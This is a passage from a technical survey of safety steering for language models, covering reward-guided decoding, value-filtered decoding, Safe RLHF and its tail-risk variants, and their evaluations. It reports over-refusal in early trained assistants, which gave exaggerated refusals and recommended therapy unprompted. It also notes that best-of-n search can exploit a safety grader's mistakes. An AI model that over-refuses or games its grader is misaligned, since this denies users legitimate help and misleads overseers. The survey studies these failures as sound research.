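The most common way to steer with V is to apply the exponential solution to one token at a time, multiplying each candidate's base probability by exp(V/λ). This only approximates the exact solution to the standard objective, which multiplies a token's probability by the average of exp(R/λ) over its possible endings. The tokenwise rule instead uses the exponential of the average reward. Suppose λ = 0.1, one token always leads to safe text, and another does so half the time. The exact solution favors the first by about 2 to 1, while the tokenwise rule favors it by exp(5), or about 148 to 1. They differ because V is the average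 reward when the base model writes the rest without steering, whereas the exact solution continues to steer later tokens and can still make the text safe after a risky one.

### Reward models that have only seen complete texts

The ARGS method (2024) skips V and scores the unfinished text with an ordinary reward model. Rashid, Wu and colleagues explain the problem with this in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025), drawing on their earlier *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (2024). A reward model learns from pairs of complete responses, and its training only pushes the preferred response's score above the other's. This training doesn't determine the score of a prefix, which can therefore be arbitrary.

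The 2024 paper proposed training on prefixes as well, giving each prefix the label of the response it came from. Rashid and colleagues show that this can also fail, because a prefix's score then depends on how often the dataset continues it badly. Suppose response A beats B, B beats both C and D, and A, C and D open with the same words. The shared opening loses to B's opening in two of the three comparisons, so training gives it the lower score, even though the best response, A, begins with it.

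Controlled decoding (Mudgal et al., 2024) avoids this by learning V from endings that the base model writes. Rashid and colleagues object to that too. In their example, the base model is equally likely to continue one prefix into a response with reward 6 or one with reward −6, so the prefix's V is 0. Another prefix always leads to a response with reward 4. Controlled decoding ranks the second prefix higher, even though only the first can lead to the best response.

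Whether that is a mistake depends on how strongly the rest of the text will be steered. The exact solution is equivalent to scoring a prefix by λ times the logarithm of the average of exp(R/λ). At λ = 1, the risky prefix scores about 5.3, higher than the reliable prefix's 4. At λ = 10, it scores about 1.7, so the reliable prefix scores higher. FaRMA, the reward model that Rashid and colleagues propose as a remedy, scores every prefix by its best possible ending, which is right only when later steering is strong enough to find that ending. This would be a poor score for safety, because almost any prefix can still end in a refusal and would therefore get the top score.

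The experiments measured general preference rather than safety. On 100 summarization prompts, the average reward was 0.98 for the base model, 1.15 for controlled decoding, 1.46 for ARGS and 2.05 for FaRMA, with standard errors of about 0.15. ARGS did at least as well as controlled decoding, even though its prefix scores are arbitrary in theory. FaRMA took 5 minutes, compared with about 30 for ARGS and controlled decoding, because it scores every token in the vocabulary in a single pass.

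A decoding method could earn a high reward while giving less varied answers. On dialogue prompts, CARDS, which resamples pieces of text until they score well enough, had the highest reward of the decoding methods at 1.92. But when it answered the same prompt ten times, the overlap between its answers was 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.29 for the base model.

### Reward-Augmented Decoding

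An earlier method, *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (Deng and Raffel, 2023), had already trained its reward model on prefixes and had been tested on toxicity. Deng and Raffel fine-tuned GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) on two million online comments that people had rated for toxicity. After every token of a comment, the model predicted the rating of the whole comment. The training loss was the squared error at each position, with position t weighted t times as much as the first because later prefixes are more informative about the whole comment.

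The prediction with the smallest squared error is the average rating of the comments that begin with the same text. The reward model therefore learns a kind of V for text finished by online commenters, but the model it steers may finish the same text quite differently.

Each new token takes three steps:

1. The language model proposes its k likeliest next tokens, where k is 20 or 50.
2. The reward model reads the text so far with each candidate added, and gives each one a score ρ between 0 and 1.
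3. The program multiplies each candidate's probability by exp(ρ/λ), rescales the results to sum to one, and draws a token.

Deng and Raffel write β for 1/λ. At λ = 0.01, a gap of 0.05 between two tokens' scores multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-scoring one by about 148. Limiting the choice to k candidates protects fluency, because a token that makes no sense is rarely among them, however high its score.

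The reward model processes text only from left to right, so it can save its computations for the earlier text and process just the new token. Even so, with 20 candidates the method required 3.4 times as much computation as running GPT-2 Large alone. For LLaMA 65B, a far larger model, it added 3%.

Deng and Raffel tested the method on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, generating 25 continuations for each prompt and scoring them with Perspective API. Diversity in the table is the number of distinct two-word sequences divided by the length of the text. GeDi and DExperts are older methods that steer generation with small language models instead of a reward model.

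| Method | Probability of toxicity | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, no steering | 0.257 | 11.31 | 0.85 |
| GeDi | 0.055 | 60.03 | 0.84 |
| DExperts | 0.021 | 32.41 | 0.84 |
| Reward-Augmented Decoding, λ = 0.1 | 0.076 | 12.54 | 0.81 |
| λ = 0.02 | 0.014 | 13.06 | 0.81 |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.005 | 13.70 | 0.81 |
| λ = 0.0033 | 0.001 | 19.97 | 0.76 |

These rows use k = 20. Lowering λ to 0.01 greatly reduces toxicity and adds about one point of perplexity. Lowering it further removes the last few toxic texts but adds more than six points and reduces variety somewhat. Raising k, the number of candidates, to 50 at λ = 0.1 increased perplexity from 12.54 to 16.86, a larger change than making λ ten times smaller.

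The paper also concludes that the method matches those that retrain the model, such as Quark, but the toxicity figures cannot support this. Deng and Raffel rescored most older methods with the mid-2023 version of Perspective but copied Quark's 0.035 from the 2022 paper, because Quark was trained on Perspective's scores and a newer version would have produced a different model. By mid-2023, Perspective was giving much lower toxicity scores. Lu and colleagues had reported a toxicity of 0.520 for unsteered GPT-2 Large, and the same model, with the same perplexity of 11.31, now scored 0.257.

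The sentiment comparison is cleaner because a fixed, public classifier scored the outputs. The task was to continue a negative prompt positively, which GPT-2 Large never did unaided. At λ = 0.033, Reward-Augmented Decoding did so 44% of the time, with a perplexity of 16.7. Quark reached 47% with a perplexity of 14.5, but it had been trained against the same classifier. With k = 50 and stronger steering, Reward-Augmented Decoding reached 64%, but its perplexity rose to 39.2.

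Steering toward positive sentiment requires a larger departure from the base model than steering toward low toxicity, because the base model seldom produces positive text. If steering keeps only the texts that make up a share s of the base model's output, the KL divergence is at least ln(1/s). This minimum is 0.03 if 97% of continuations are already clean, and 4.6 if 1% are positive.

Larger models were harder to steer. For LLaMA 65B, the probability of toxicity fell from 0.215 to 0.081 at λ = 0.01. It reached 0.019 only at λ = 0.002, where perplexity had risen from 10.4 to 28.6. Deng and Raffel suspect this is because LLaMA splits words into different tokens from those the reward model was trained on.

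### A second opinion on toxicity

Troshin, Niculae and Fokkens (2024) reran the method a year later in *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation*. They scored the output with Perspective as it was in June and July 2024, and with a RoBERTa-based classifier that anyone can download and keep.

Perspective's scores had hardly changed. With k = 20, it put the probability of toxicity at 0.077 for λ = 0.1 and 0.005 for λ = 0.01, while the open classifier gave 0.223 and 0.052. The tenfold gap at λ = 0.01 proves little alone, because two classifiers can have different thresholds for toxicity. The difference in improvement is stronger evidence. Between those two settings, toxicity fell by a factor of 15 according to Perspective but only 4 according to the open classifier. A constant false-positive rate in the open classifier would not explain this, because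 its figure dropped to 0.011 under still stronger steering. A more likely explanation is that the reward model was trained on ratings published by Jigsaw, which also built Perspective, so the two may miss the same kinds of toxic text.

Troshin and colleagues also used a better check on fluency, MAUVE, which compares a collection of steered texts with a collection of unsteered ones and gives 1 when the two have the same distribution. The score was 0.96 at λ = 0.1, 0.93 at λ = 0.01 and 0.69 at λ = 0.0033. They also reran DExperts with the same sampling settings as their own faster version of the method, and it still had the worse balance of toxicity and fluency, so its high perplexity in the table was not just due to its sampling settings.

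The faster version, like FaRMA, scores all candidates at once. It matched the original when toxicity was measured by each prompt's highest score, averaged across prompts. But when both had a 0.005 probability of toxicity, its perplexity was 15.8, compared with 12.6 for the original.

In one example from Troshin and colleagues, the model continues a news report about a woman who received text messages from her attacker, one of which begins "If I". Under weak steering, the message became a threat to kill. Under the strongest steering, the attacker wrote that if they could meet anybody face to face, they would choose her. Perspective gave this version a toxicity score of 0.24. A reader who knows who sent it may find it just as frightening as the threat, and Troshin and colleagues warn that a very low toxicity score does not make a text safe.

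### Keeping every token that is safe enough

Reweighting by exp(V/λ) changes the odds between any two tokens whose values differ, even if both would lead to safe text. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, propose a simpler rule. Choose a threshold c, forbid every token that would bring V below c, and leave the proportions among the rest alone:

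q(token) = p(token) / Z if V ≥ c, and 0 otherwise

Here Z is the total probability that the base model assigns to the tokens that pass. Among all distributions that avoid the forbidden tokens, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the base model, ln(1/Z).

Suppose there are three candidates for the next token:

| Token | Base probability | V | Filter, c = 0.5 | exp(V/λ), λ = 1 | exp(V/λ), λ = 0.1 |
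|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.05 | under 0.0001 |

At λ = 1, reweighting leaves the dangerous token C with almost half its probability. At λ = 0.1, it removes C but also raises the two-to-one preference for A over B to more than five to one, even though A and B barely differ in safety and B may have been the better word. The filter removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B at two to one.

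If V is exact, the filter never makes a safe ending less likely than under the base model, and every prefix it produces has at least a probability c of ending safely. Both guarantees require at least one token to pass the filter at every step. Because the V of a prefix is the average of V over its possible next tokens, a prefix at or above c always has a next token at or above c. The filter can therefore reject every token only at the first step, when the prompt is so dangerous that every possible first token falls below c.

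### How often the filter disturbs a safe text

An intervention is unnecessary if the base model's text would have been safe anyway. This happens when V dips below c at some point in a text that later recovers. Let p be the probability that the base model answers a given prompt safely. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among the safe answers to that prompt,

share disturbed ≤ c/(1 − c) · (1 − p)/p

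The proof uses the odds of an unsafe ending, (1 − V)/V, divided by their value at the start. Among texts that turn out safe, this ratio begins at 1 and its average stays at 1 throughout. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about fair games, the probability that such a quantity ever reaches a is at most 1/a. V falls below c only if the ratio rises above (1 − c)/c · p/(1 − p), so the bound is the inverse of that number. This means that if V is a true probability, texts that look very dangerous halfway through rarely turn out to be harmless.

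For p = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the filter disturbs at most 11% of safe answers. Lowering c to 0.2 reduces this bound to 2.8%. For p = 0.5 and c = 0.5, the bound is 100%, so it is uninformative for prompts that the base model handles badly. The same bound holds on average over the safe answers to all prompts, with p replaced by the overall share of safe answers. If that share is 86% and c = 0.5, the bound is 16%.

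In practice nobody has the exact V, so Einbinder and colleagues estimate it with a small neural network that reads the language model's internal state after each token. They trained the network on 5,000 prompts per dataset, with 16 or 24 responses to each, and gave every token the label of its complete response. With this estimate in place of the exact V, the average of (1 − V)/V no longer behaves as the proof requires, so the bound fails.

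They recover it by calibration. They take held-out responses known to be safe, record the lowest estimated V in each, and set c so that about a fraction α of these minimums fall below it. If new prompts come from the same source as the old ones, the filter then alters at most a fraction α of new safe responses on average, however bad the estimate of V is. In their tests, the actual fraction stayed close to α.

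Nothing similar restores the safety guarantees. If the estimate of V is poor, dangerous text can pass the filter while the operator still sees the promised α. Prompts designed to fool the system also break the assumption that new prompts resemble old ones.

### When the estimate of V is wrong

An error in V changes the filter's behavior only if it moves a token's estimated value across the threshold. In the example above, every estimate could be off by up to 0.3 and the filter would still keep A and B and reject C. With reweighting at λ = 0.1, errors of 0.1 could swap the values of A and B. B would then become the more likely token, with probability 0.58. In general, if no error exceeds η, reweighting can put up to tanh(η/2λ) of the probability on the wrong tokens. For η = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, that is 46%.

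The advantage disappears near the threshold c, where an error of 0.02 can reduce the probability of a token with a true V of 0.51 to zero. A large error can also cause a wrong decision far from c. If the estimator gives 0.95 to a token whose true V is 0.05, the filter lets it through.

Calibration sets the threshold c by the order of the estimates, so overconfident estimates do no harm if they rank texts well. This matters because the network separated safe from unsafe responses well on all three test datasets but was poorly calibrated. Even in the first quarter of the text, its ranking score was above 0.95 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance), while its calibration error was between 13% and 20%, which is poor by the usual standard.

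Einbinder and colleagues also added random noise to the estimates and compared the filter with controlled decoding. The filter produced the higher share of harmless responses in 14 of 15 comparisons, which they take as evidence of robustness. This evidence is weak because the filter can score higher and still lose more to noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the datasets, the filter did better at every noise level, but its share fell from 0.935 without noise to 0.875 with the most noise, while controlled decoding stayed at 0.795. Controlled decoding also ran at λ = 5, where even a gap of 1 in V changes the odds by only 22%, so noise in the estimates could have little effect on it.

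### What safety cost in the tests

The experiments used three small instruction-following models and prompts from HH-RLHF, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, public datasets that include many harmful requests. The baselines were the base model, ARGS, controlled decoding and CARDS, and all the steering methods used the same estimate of V. To save time, the filter first draws one token. If that token fails, it draws up to 39 more and takes the first that passes, or the one with the highest V if none passes.

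| Allowed share α of safe responses disturbed | Harmless, HH-RLHF | Helpful, HH-RLHF | Unchanged, HH-RLHF | Harmless, BeaverTails | Helpful, BeaverTails | Unchanged, BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.830 | 0.500 | 83% | 0.865 | 0.570 | 85% |
| 0.25 | 0.895 | 0.475 | 64% | 0.855 | 0.555 | 69% |
| 0.45 | 0.935 | 0.450 | 44% | 0.900 | 0.560 | 48% |
| 0.65 | 0.960 | 0.430 | 31% | 0.925 | 0.510 | 31% |
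| 0.85 | 0.960 | 0.420 | 13% | 0.950 | 0.470 | 15% |

The base model was harmless 84% of the time on HH-RLHF and 86% on BeaverTails, so the filter brought no measurable gain in safety at α = 0.05, the setting that best fits the word "selective". Cutting the share of harmful responses on HH-RLHF from 16% to 6.5% required letting the filter alter up to 45% of safe ones. The other methods, however, altered every response. The filter's output also scored as closest in meaning to the base model's on all three datasets. The filter balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods, with no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

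The judge was instructed to count a response as helpful if it did what the user asked, even if the user asked for help with a crime, and to count refusals and safer alternatives as unhelpful. Part of the drop in helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.42 therefore comes from the filter preventing harmful responses, as intended, and the table does not separate this from over-refusal. Einbinder and colleagues also analyzed the safe responses separately and found a significant loss of helpfulness with the other methods but not with the filter.

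The harmlessness column has the same problem as Perspective, because one model, Llama-3.1-8B, labeled the responses that trained the estimate of V and then judged the results. Its labels matched the researchers' on 91.4% of a balanced sample of 280 responses (a kappa of about 0.83), but they had adjusted its instructions by hand to improve that agreement. The instructions also require it to label any response that contains a slur unsafe, even one that quotes the slur to condemn it.

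In some of the printed examples, the filter works as intended. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the base model gave advice on planning a heist, while the filtered version discussed appraising and collecting jewelry. In another example, the base model was politely declining to discuss Molotov cocktails when the filter rejected one of its words, and the replacement led to a description of what they are made of. Such accidents could not make the output less safe on average if V were exact, but they can when V is estimated, and each unnecessary intervention risks another accident.

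### Charging for the effect on token probabilities

The filter limits damage by intervening rarely. Entesari and colleagues instead intervene at every token and penalize each change according to its effect on the model's output. Their method adds a vector u to the model's internal state just before the last layer, which converts that state into a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. Penalizing the length of u would not reliably limit its effect, because two vectors of equal length can change the output very differently. For example, one may raise the score of a word that was already likely, while the other shifts only the scores of words the model would almost never use.

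The penalty is half the variance of the changes in the raw scores, weighting each token by its base probability. For small changes, this is almost exactly the KL divergence at that position. A vector that raises all scores equally has zero penalty, as it should, because it leaves every probability unchanged.

The approximation becomes less accurate as changes grow. If u raises the score of a single token by δ, and that token has probability p, the penalty is ½ · p(1 − p) · δ². For p = 0.5 and δ = 1, this gives 0.125, against a true KL divergence of 0.111. But for p = 0.001 and δ = 10, the penalty is only 0.05, while the token's probability jumps from 0.1% to 96% and the true KL divergence is 6.4. The penalty is therefore small for a change that one would want it to catch. Entesari and colleagues prove that the penalty is accurate for small interventions and state that they do not guarantee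 its accuracy for large ones.

In the 100-prompt test described earlier, a penalty on the length of u kept the drift to 0.9, compared with 47.5 for the variance penalty, but the reward was only 8.39, lower than that of best-of-256. Another recent steering method, AISP, reached a reward of 9.28 with a drift of 304. These drift figures were measured on texts that the base model wrote, so they miss any drift that occurs once the steered model has produced text unlike the base model's.

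Across preference and coding tasks, Entesari and colleagues report the highest average reward for their method in six of seven combinations of task and model, including a tie with best-of-n at 73.3% of unit tests passed. The program returned the best of 256 or 1,024 responses generated for each prompt.

None of these tasks measured safety. If the reward came from a safety grader, searching a thousand responses for the highest score would tend to find the grader's mistakes. The penalty might not help, because it measures how much the probabilities change, not whether the change is an improvement. If a model is about equally likely to open with a refusal or with "Sure", a small change that incurs little penalty can determine whether a dangerous answer follows.

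## Harm as a separate cost with a limit: Safe RLHF

An assistant has to help the user and avoid doing harm, but these objectives conflict when a user asks for advice on robbing a bank. A toxicity score measures only one kind of harm and does not measure helpfulness. Safe reinforcement learning from human feedback (Safe RLHF), a training method from Peking University, scores helpfulness and harm separately and limits the average harm. This limit requires a score with a meaningful zero, which reward models normally lack because of how they are trained.

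### What comparisons can teach a reward model

Most reward models learn from choices between two responses to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, links those choices to scores:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

If A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.9, the gap is 1.1 and the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 75%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. If raters prefer A three times out of four, the two scores should end up about 1.1 apart.

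Only the gap between two scores affects the predicted choices. Scores of 102.0 and 100.9 predict the same choices as any other pair with the same gap, so no number of comparisons can determine which pair is right. Adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt wouldn't change the predictions either, because raters never compare answers to different prompts. Comparisons can establish that half a bomb recipe is safer than a whole one, but not that both are unacceptable.

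The missing zero doesn't matter for the standard objective, because adding a constant c to every score multiplies every response's weight by exp(c/λ), and dividing by Z(x) cancels that factor. It matters only when someone wants to require that harm stay below a certain level.

### Two conflicting judgments in one score

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected two sets of comparisons for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Some crowdworkers asked a model for help and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. Others tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. The researchers then trained a single reward model on both sets, treating the more harmful reply as the worse one.

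The two sets conflicted. A reward model that learned only from the helpfulness choices did much worse than chance at predicting which reply was less harmful, and vice versa. This makes sense because a fuller answer about robbing a bank is both more helpful and more harmful. Large models could learn from both sets at once, perhaps by first identifying the kind of request and then scoring the reply accordingly. Giving the harm comparisons ten times the weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the largest.

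Training an assistant on the combined score was harder. Many early versions gave the same exaggerated replies to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and earns a high score on a harmful prompt. Their data also contained few good answers to bad requests, because the crowdworkers had kept steering those conversations toward the worse reply.

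They partly fixed this by training on more prompts that asked for ordinary help. The mix of prompts therefore indirectly controlled how much helpfulness they gave up for safety. A single score also doesn't show whether an answer lost points for being useless or for being dangerous.

### A cost with a zero point

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had raters judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Raters first marked each answer safe or unsafe, with safe meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, from hate speech to financial crime. They then ranked pairs of answers twice, once on each criterion. If someone asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed and well-organized reply should win on helpfulness and lose on harmlessness.

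The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model R. The harmlessness rankings and the safe/unsafe labels together train a cost model C, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. To fix its zero, Dai and colleagues imagine a response exactly on the border between safe and unsafe and give it a cost of 0. An unsafe label then counts as a judgment that the answer is more harmful than this imaginary one, and the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

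P(a rater marks the answer unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−C))

A cost of 0 means a 50% chance of an unsafe label, a cost of 3 means 95%, and a cost of −3 means 5%. These probabilities are approximate because the cost also has to fit the rankings.

Both kinds of data seem necessary, because training reduced harm much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safe/unsafe classifier as the cost. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced this labeling method, provides some evidence that R and C measure different things, since the helpfulness reward had no significant correlation with the safe label.

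### A price for harm that adjusts itself

Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they settled for a limit L on the average cost:

maximise E[R] while keeping E[C] ≤ L

The usual way to solve such a problem is to charge for harm at a price μ, called a Lagrange multiplier. (The paper writes λ, which here already stands for the price of KL divergence.) Training then maximises

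E[R] − μ · (E[C] − L)

and adjusts μ as it goes:

ln(new μ) = ln μ + α · μ · (E[C] − L)

Here α is the step size. μ rises while the average cost is above the limit, which increases the penalty on harm, and falls once the average is below the limit, which lets training give more weight to helpfulness. Updating the logarithm of μ keeps μ positive.

In the last round of training, the limit L was −3, α was 0.04 and μ started at 1. Suppose the average cost is 2, or 5 above the limit. Then ln μ rises from 0 to 0.04 × 1 × 5 = 0.2, and μ rises to 1.22. If the average cost then drops to −5, or 2 below the limit, ln μ falls by 0.04 × 1.22 × 2, or about 0.098, to 0.102, and μ falls to 1.11. The program also divides the combined score by 1 + μ, so harm's share of the total weight rises from 50% to 55% and then falls to 53%.

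At any point in training, R − μC is an ordinary reward. The method also keeps a KL penalty, so the exponential solution still applies with R − μC in place of R.

### Three rounds of training

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small assistant based on Meta's LLaMA, and trained it in three rounds. In each round they collected new answers and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and trained the assistant. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest version and added the prompts that worked to the prompt set. One prompt asked for the ideal murder weapon. The assistant refused, discussed concealed knives and semiautomatic guns, and then refused again.

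Crowdworkers marked 53.08% of Alpaca's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. When people compared the two models' answers directly, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher on helpfulness and 238 higher on harmlessness, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. With GPT-4 as the judge, the leads were 245 points on helpfulness and 268 on harmlessness.

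These gains on both objectives are large, and human raters confirmed them. But they are weak evidence about over-refusal, because many of the evaluation prompts were designed to test safety and the study does not separately report how often the model refused harmless requests.

To test whether it helps to adjust the weight on harm during training, Dai and colleagues also trained models on R − μC with seven fixed values of μ, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved one objective but worsened the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4 still rated the resulting models below the one trained with Safe RLHF.

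This is a little surprising, because in theory the constrained problem has the same solution as maximising R − μC with one correct, fixed μ. Perhaps none of the seven values was close enough to it. Changing μ during training may also help the model learn, by penalising harm heavily early on and less later.

### What an average lets through

A limit on the average cost lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model gives one answer with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of 0 even though the second answer is unsafe.

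The formula for unsafe labels shows how bad this trade is. Lowering one answer's cost from −5 to −10 reduces its chance of an unsafe label from 0.7% to almost nothing. The average cost then stays the same if another answer's cost rises from 0 to 5, but that answer's chance of an unsafe label rises from 50% to 99.3%.

It also happens in practice. When Peng and colleagues applied Safe RLHF to Llama3.2-3B, the average cost fell to −6.92, but only 76.74% of the answers had a cost of 0 or less. Almost a quarter were unsafe by the cost model's standard.

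To fix this, they replace C with max(C, 0), so that only positive costs count. In the example, the costs become 0 and 5, and the safe answer can no longer offset the unsafe one. With this change, the weight on harm never decreases, although it has an upper limit.

| Starting model and method | Change in helpfulness reward | Safe answers, cost model | Safe answers, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
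| Alpaca-7B, positive costs only | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B, positive costs only | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The new rule did better on every measure. GPT-4's judgments are the better evidence, because the other two columns come from the reward and cost models that also guided the training. GPT-4 rated far fewer answers safe than the cost model did, but most of the prompts in the GPT-4 test came from other datasets, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret.

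### Limits on the worst cases

Another response is to apply the limit to the worst cases, the tail of the distribution. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) defines conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure also used in finance, as the average reward over the worst fraction of outcomes.

Suppose 999 answers in 1,000 have a cost of −5 and one has a cost of 20. The overall average is −4.975, well within a limit of −3. The worst 1%, which is the harmful answer and nine ordinary ones, averages −2.5 and breaks the limit, but the worst 2% averages −3.75 and satisfies it. A limit on the tail average can therefore miss a rare, very harmful answer if the tail includes too many answers.

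*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the trained model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. The method sorts each model's costs from lowest to highest, compares the two lists rank by rank, and adds up the gaps wherever the trained model is safer. Training must push this total above a set minimum. Giving more weight to the highest costs makes the method focus on the worst cases.

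The total leaves out ranks at which the new model has become more harmful, so a model could in principle satisfy the constraint by making its safe answers safer while its worst ones got worse. The paper's guarantee holds only if the new model is no more harmful at any rank, though Chittepu and colleagues report that such increases in harm usually shrink toward zero by the end of training.

They tested the method on Qwen2.5-3B, using their cost model to judge safety. The starting model gave safe answers 55% of the time and Safe RLHF 93%. The CVaR version, which weighted only the tail, reached 97%. Equal weights gave 92%, so the improvement seems to come from emphasizing the tail. The CVaR version was less helpful than Safe RLHF and had a higher average cost. Three versions with gentler weighting reached 96% and were about as helpful as Safe RLHF.

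The advantage was smaller on HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts not used in training. GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful than Safe RLHF on 28.6% of prompts, more harmful on 24.9%, and tied on the rest. The CVaR version's win rate varied by about 8 percentage points between runs, so the difference is not clear. One of the gentler versions did better, winning on 28.0% of prompts and losing on 19.9%.

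### Who decides what counts as too much harm

In all these methods, someone has to choose the limit. Dai and colleagues used 0 in the first round and −3 afterwards. In their comparison, Chittepu and colleagues gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10 to match the improvement of 10 that they required of their own method. Since the cost is roughly the log-odds of an unsafe label, none of these numbers corresponds to an amount of injury or a number of victims.

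A model that meets the limit in training may still exceed it afterwards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF offers no formal assurance against this. It proposes a constraint that holds with a stated probability, though that assurance covers only the cost model's scores and not the harm itself.

The scores depend on the raters. Dai and colleagues selected about 70 people from some 200 candidates, requiring them to match at least 90% of the researchers' answers on a test. Even so, the raters agreed with each other only 66.5% of the time on safety and 69.0% on helpfulness. With chance agreement at 50%, the safety figure gives a kappa of about 0.33, which is low. Asking about safety and helpfulness separately did help, because raters who gave one overall preference agreed only 61.7% of the time.

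The definition of harm is also debatable in places. One of its 14 categories, "Controversial Topics, Politics", covers discussions of divisive topics. If raters applied it literally, they would label a balanced account of a political dispute as harmful, and training would push the assistant to avoid the subject. The cost model adds its own errors. On test data, it matched the raters' safe/unsafe labels 95.6% of the time in the first round but only about 85% in the next two, after the researchers had added prompts designed to fool the assistant.

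Dai and colleagues released their data, and other researchers have used their reward and cost models, including in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Using the same models makes methods easier to compare, but it carries the same risk of circular testing as Perspective API did.

### One calibrated score for use during decoding

Safe RLHF requires retraining the model whenever the limit changes. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) introduces LARA, which avoids this by calculating μ in advance and using R − μC as the score in an existing decoding method.

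For any fixed μ, the best distribution q is again the exponential solution, with R − μC as the reward. As μ increases, the average cost under q falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost within each prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by λ. A program can therefore find the right μ by bisection, trying a larger μ when the average cost is above the limit and a smaller one when it is below.

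Suppose a model is equally likely to give a risky reply with R = 2 and C = 3 or a cautious one with R = 1 and C = −4, and that λ = 1 and the limit is −2. At μ = 0, the risky reply has 73% of the probability and the average cost is 1.1, which is too high. At μ = 1, the risky reply almost disappears and the average cost is −3.98, which is lower than necessary. The search ends at μ = 0.27, where the average cost is exactly −2. LARA still has the weakness of average limits, because the risky reply keeps 29% of the probability even though the limit is met.

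In practice, Chittepu and colleagues drew 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts from the starting model and used them to estimate μ. They then applied the score to best-of-20 with Llama-3.2-3B:

| Limit on average cost | Calculated μ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none exists | – |

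Harm stayed within every achievable limit. Where μ is above zero, the exact solution would land on the limit. The measured harm falls slightly below it, probably because best-of-20 only approximates that solution. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 raises μ, the weight on harm, tenfold, because best-of-20 can choose only among responses that the model already writes.

The main experiments used a limit of −4 for Llama and a looser limit of 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, which Chittepu and colleagues chose because Qwen started with a higher average cost. The limits therefore reflected what each model could achieve, and calculating μ does not establish whether that was safe enough.

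They compared the calculated weight for Llama, 0.6, with hand-set weights of 0 and 2.0, scoring the answers with the reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. With a weight of 0, which ignores harm, best-of-n gave very harmful answers. A weight of 2.0 made the answers less helpful while barely reducing harm. The calculated weight balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than any other decoding method, but Safe RLHF did better. Since the hand-set weights were both far from 0.6, the test doesn't show that the calculation beats a careful manual search, though it is quicker.

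The theory covers only complete responses. For methods that score each token, the calculated μ is just a reasonable guess, and the results were poor. Three such methods reduced harm but were less helpful than the unsteered model: ARGS, a related method trained on partial responses, and a form of controlled decoding.

When GPT-4o-mini judged the best-of-n answers, it gave nearly the same ratings for all three weights. Chittepu and colleagues argue that this judge does not clearly separate helpfulness from harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Safe RLHF models. That is plausible, but the Safe RLHF models learned from labels collected in the same way as those behind LARA's scores, so both may miss the same problems.

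## Written rules scored one by one: rule-based rewards and a 329-item rubric

In Safe RLHF, a cost of 3 means that raters would almost certainly mark an answer unsafe, but the number doesn't show whether the problem is an insult, a bomb recipe, or something else. If the developer's policy changes, people have to label new answers before the cost model can learn the change.

Some developers instead write the policy as separate statements that a grader can check one at a time, such as "the response contains an apology". A formula then combines the results into a reward. Anyone can read such a reward line by line, and a developer can change one line without collecting new ratings.

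### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

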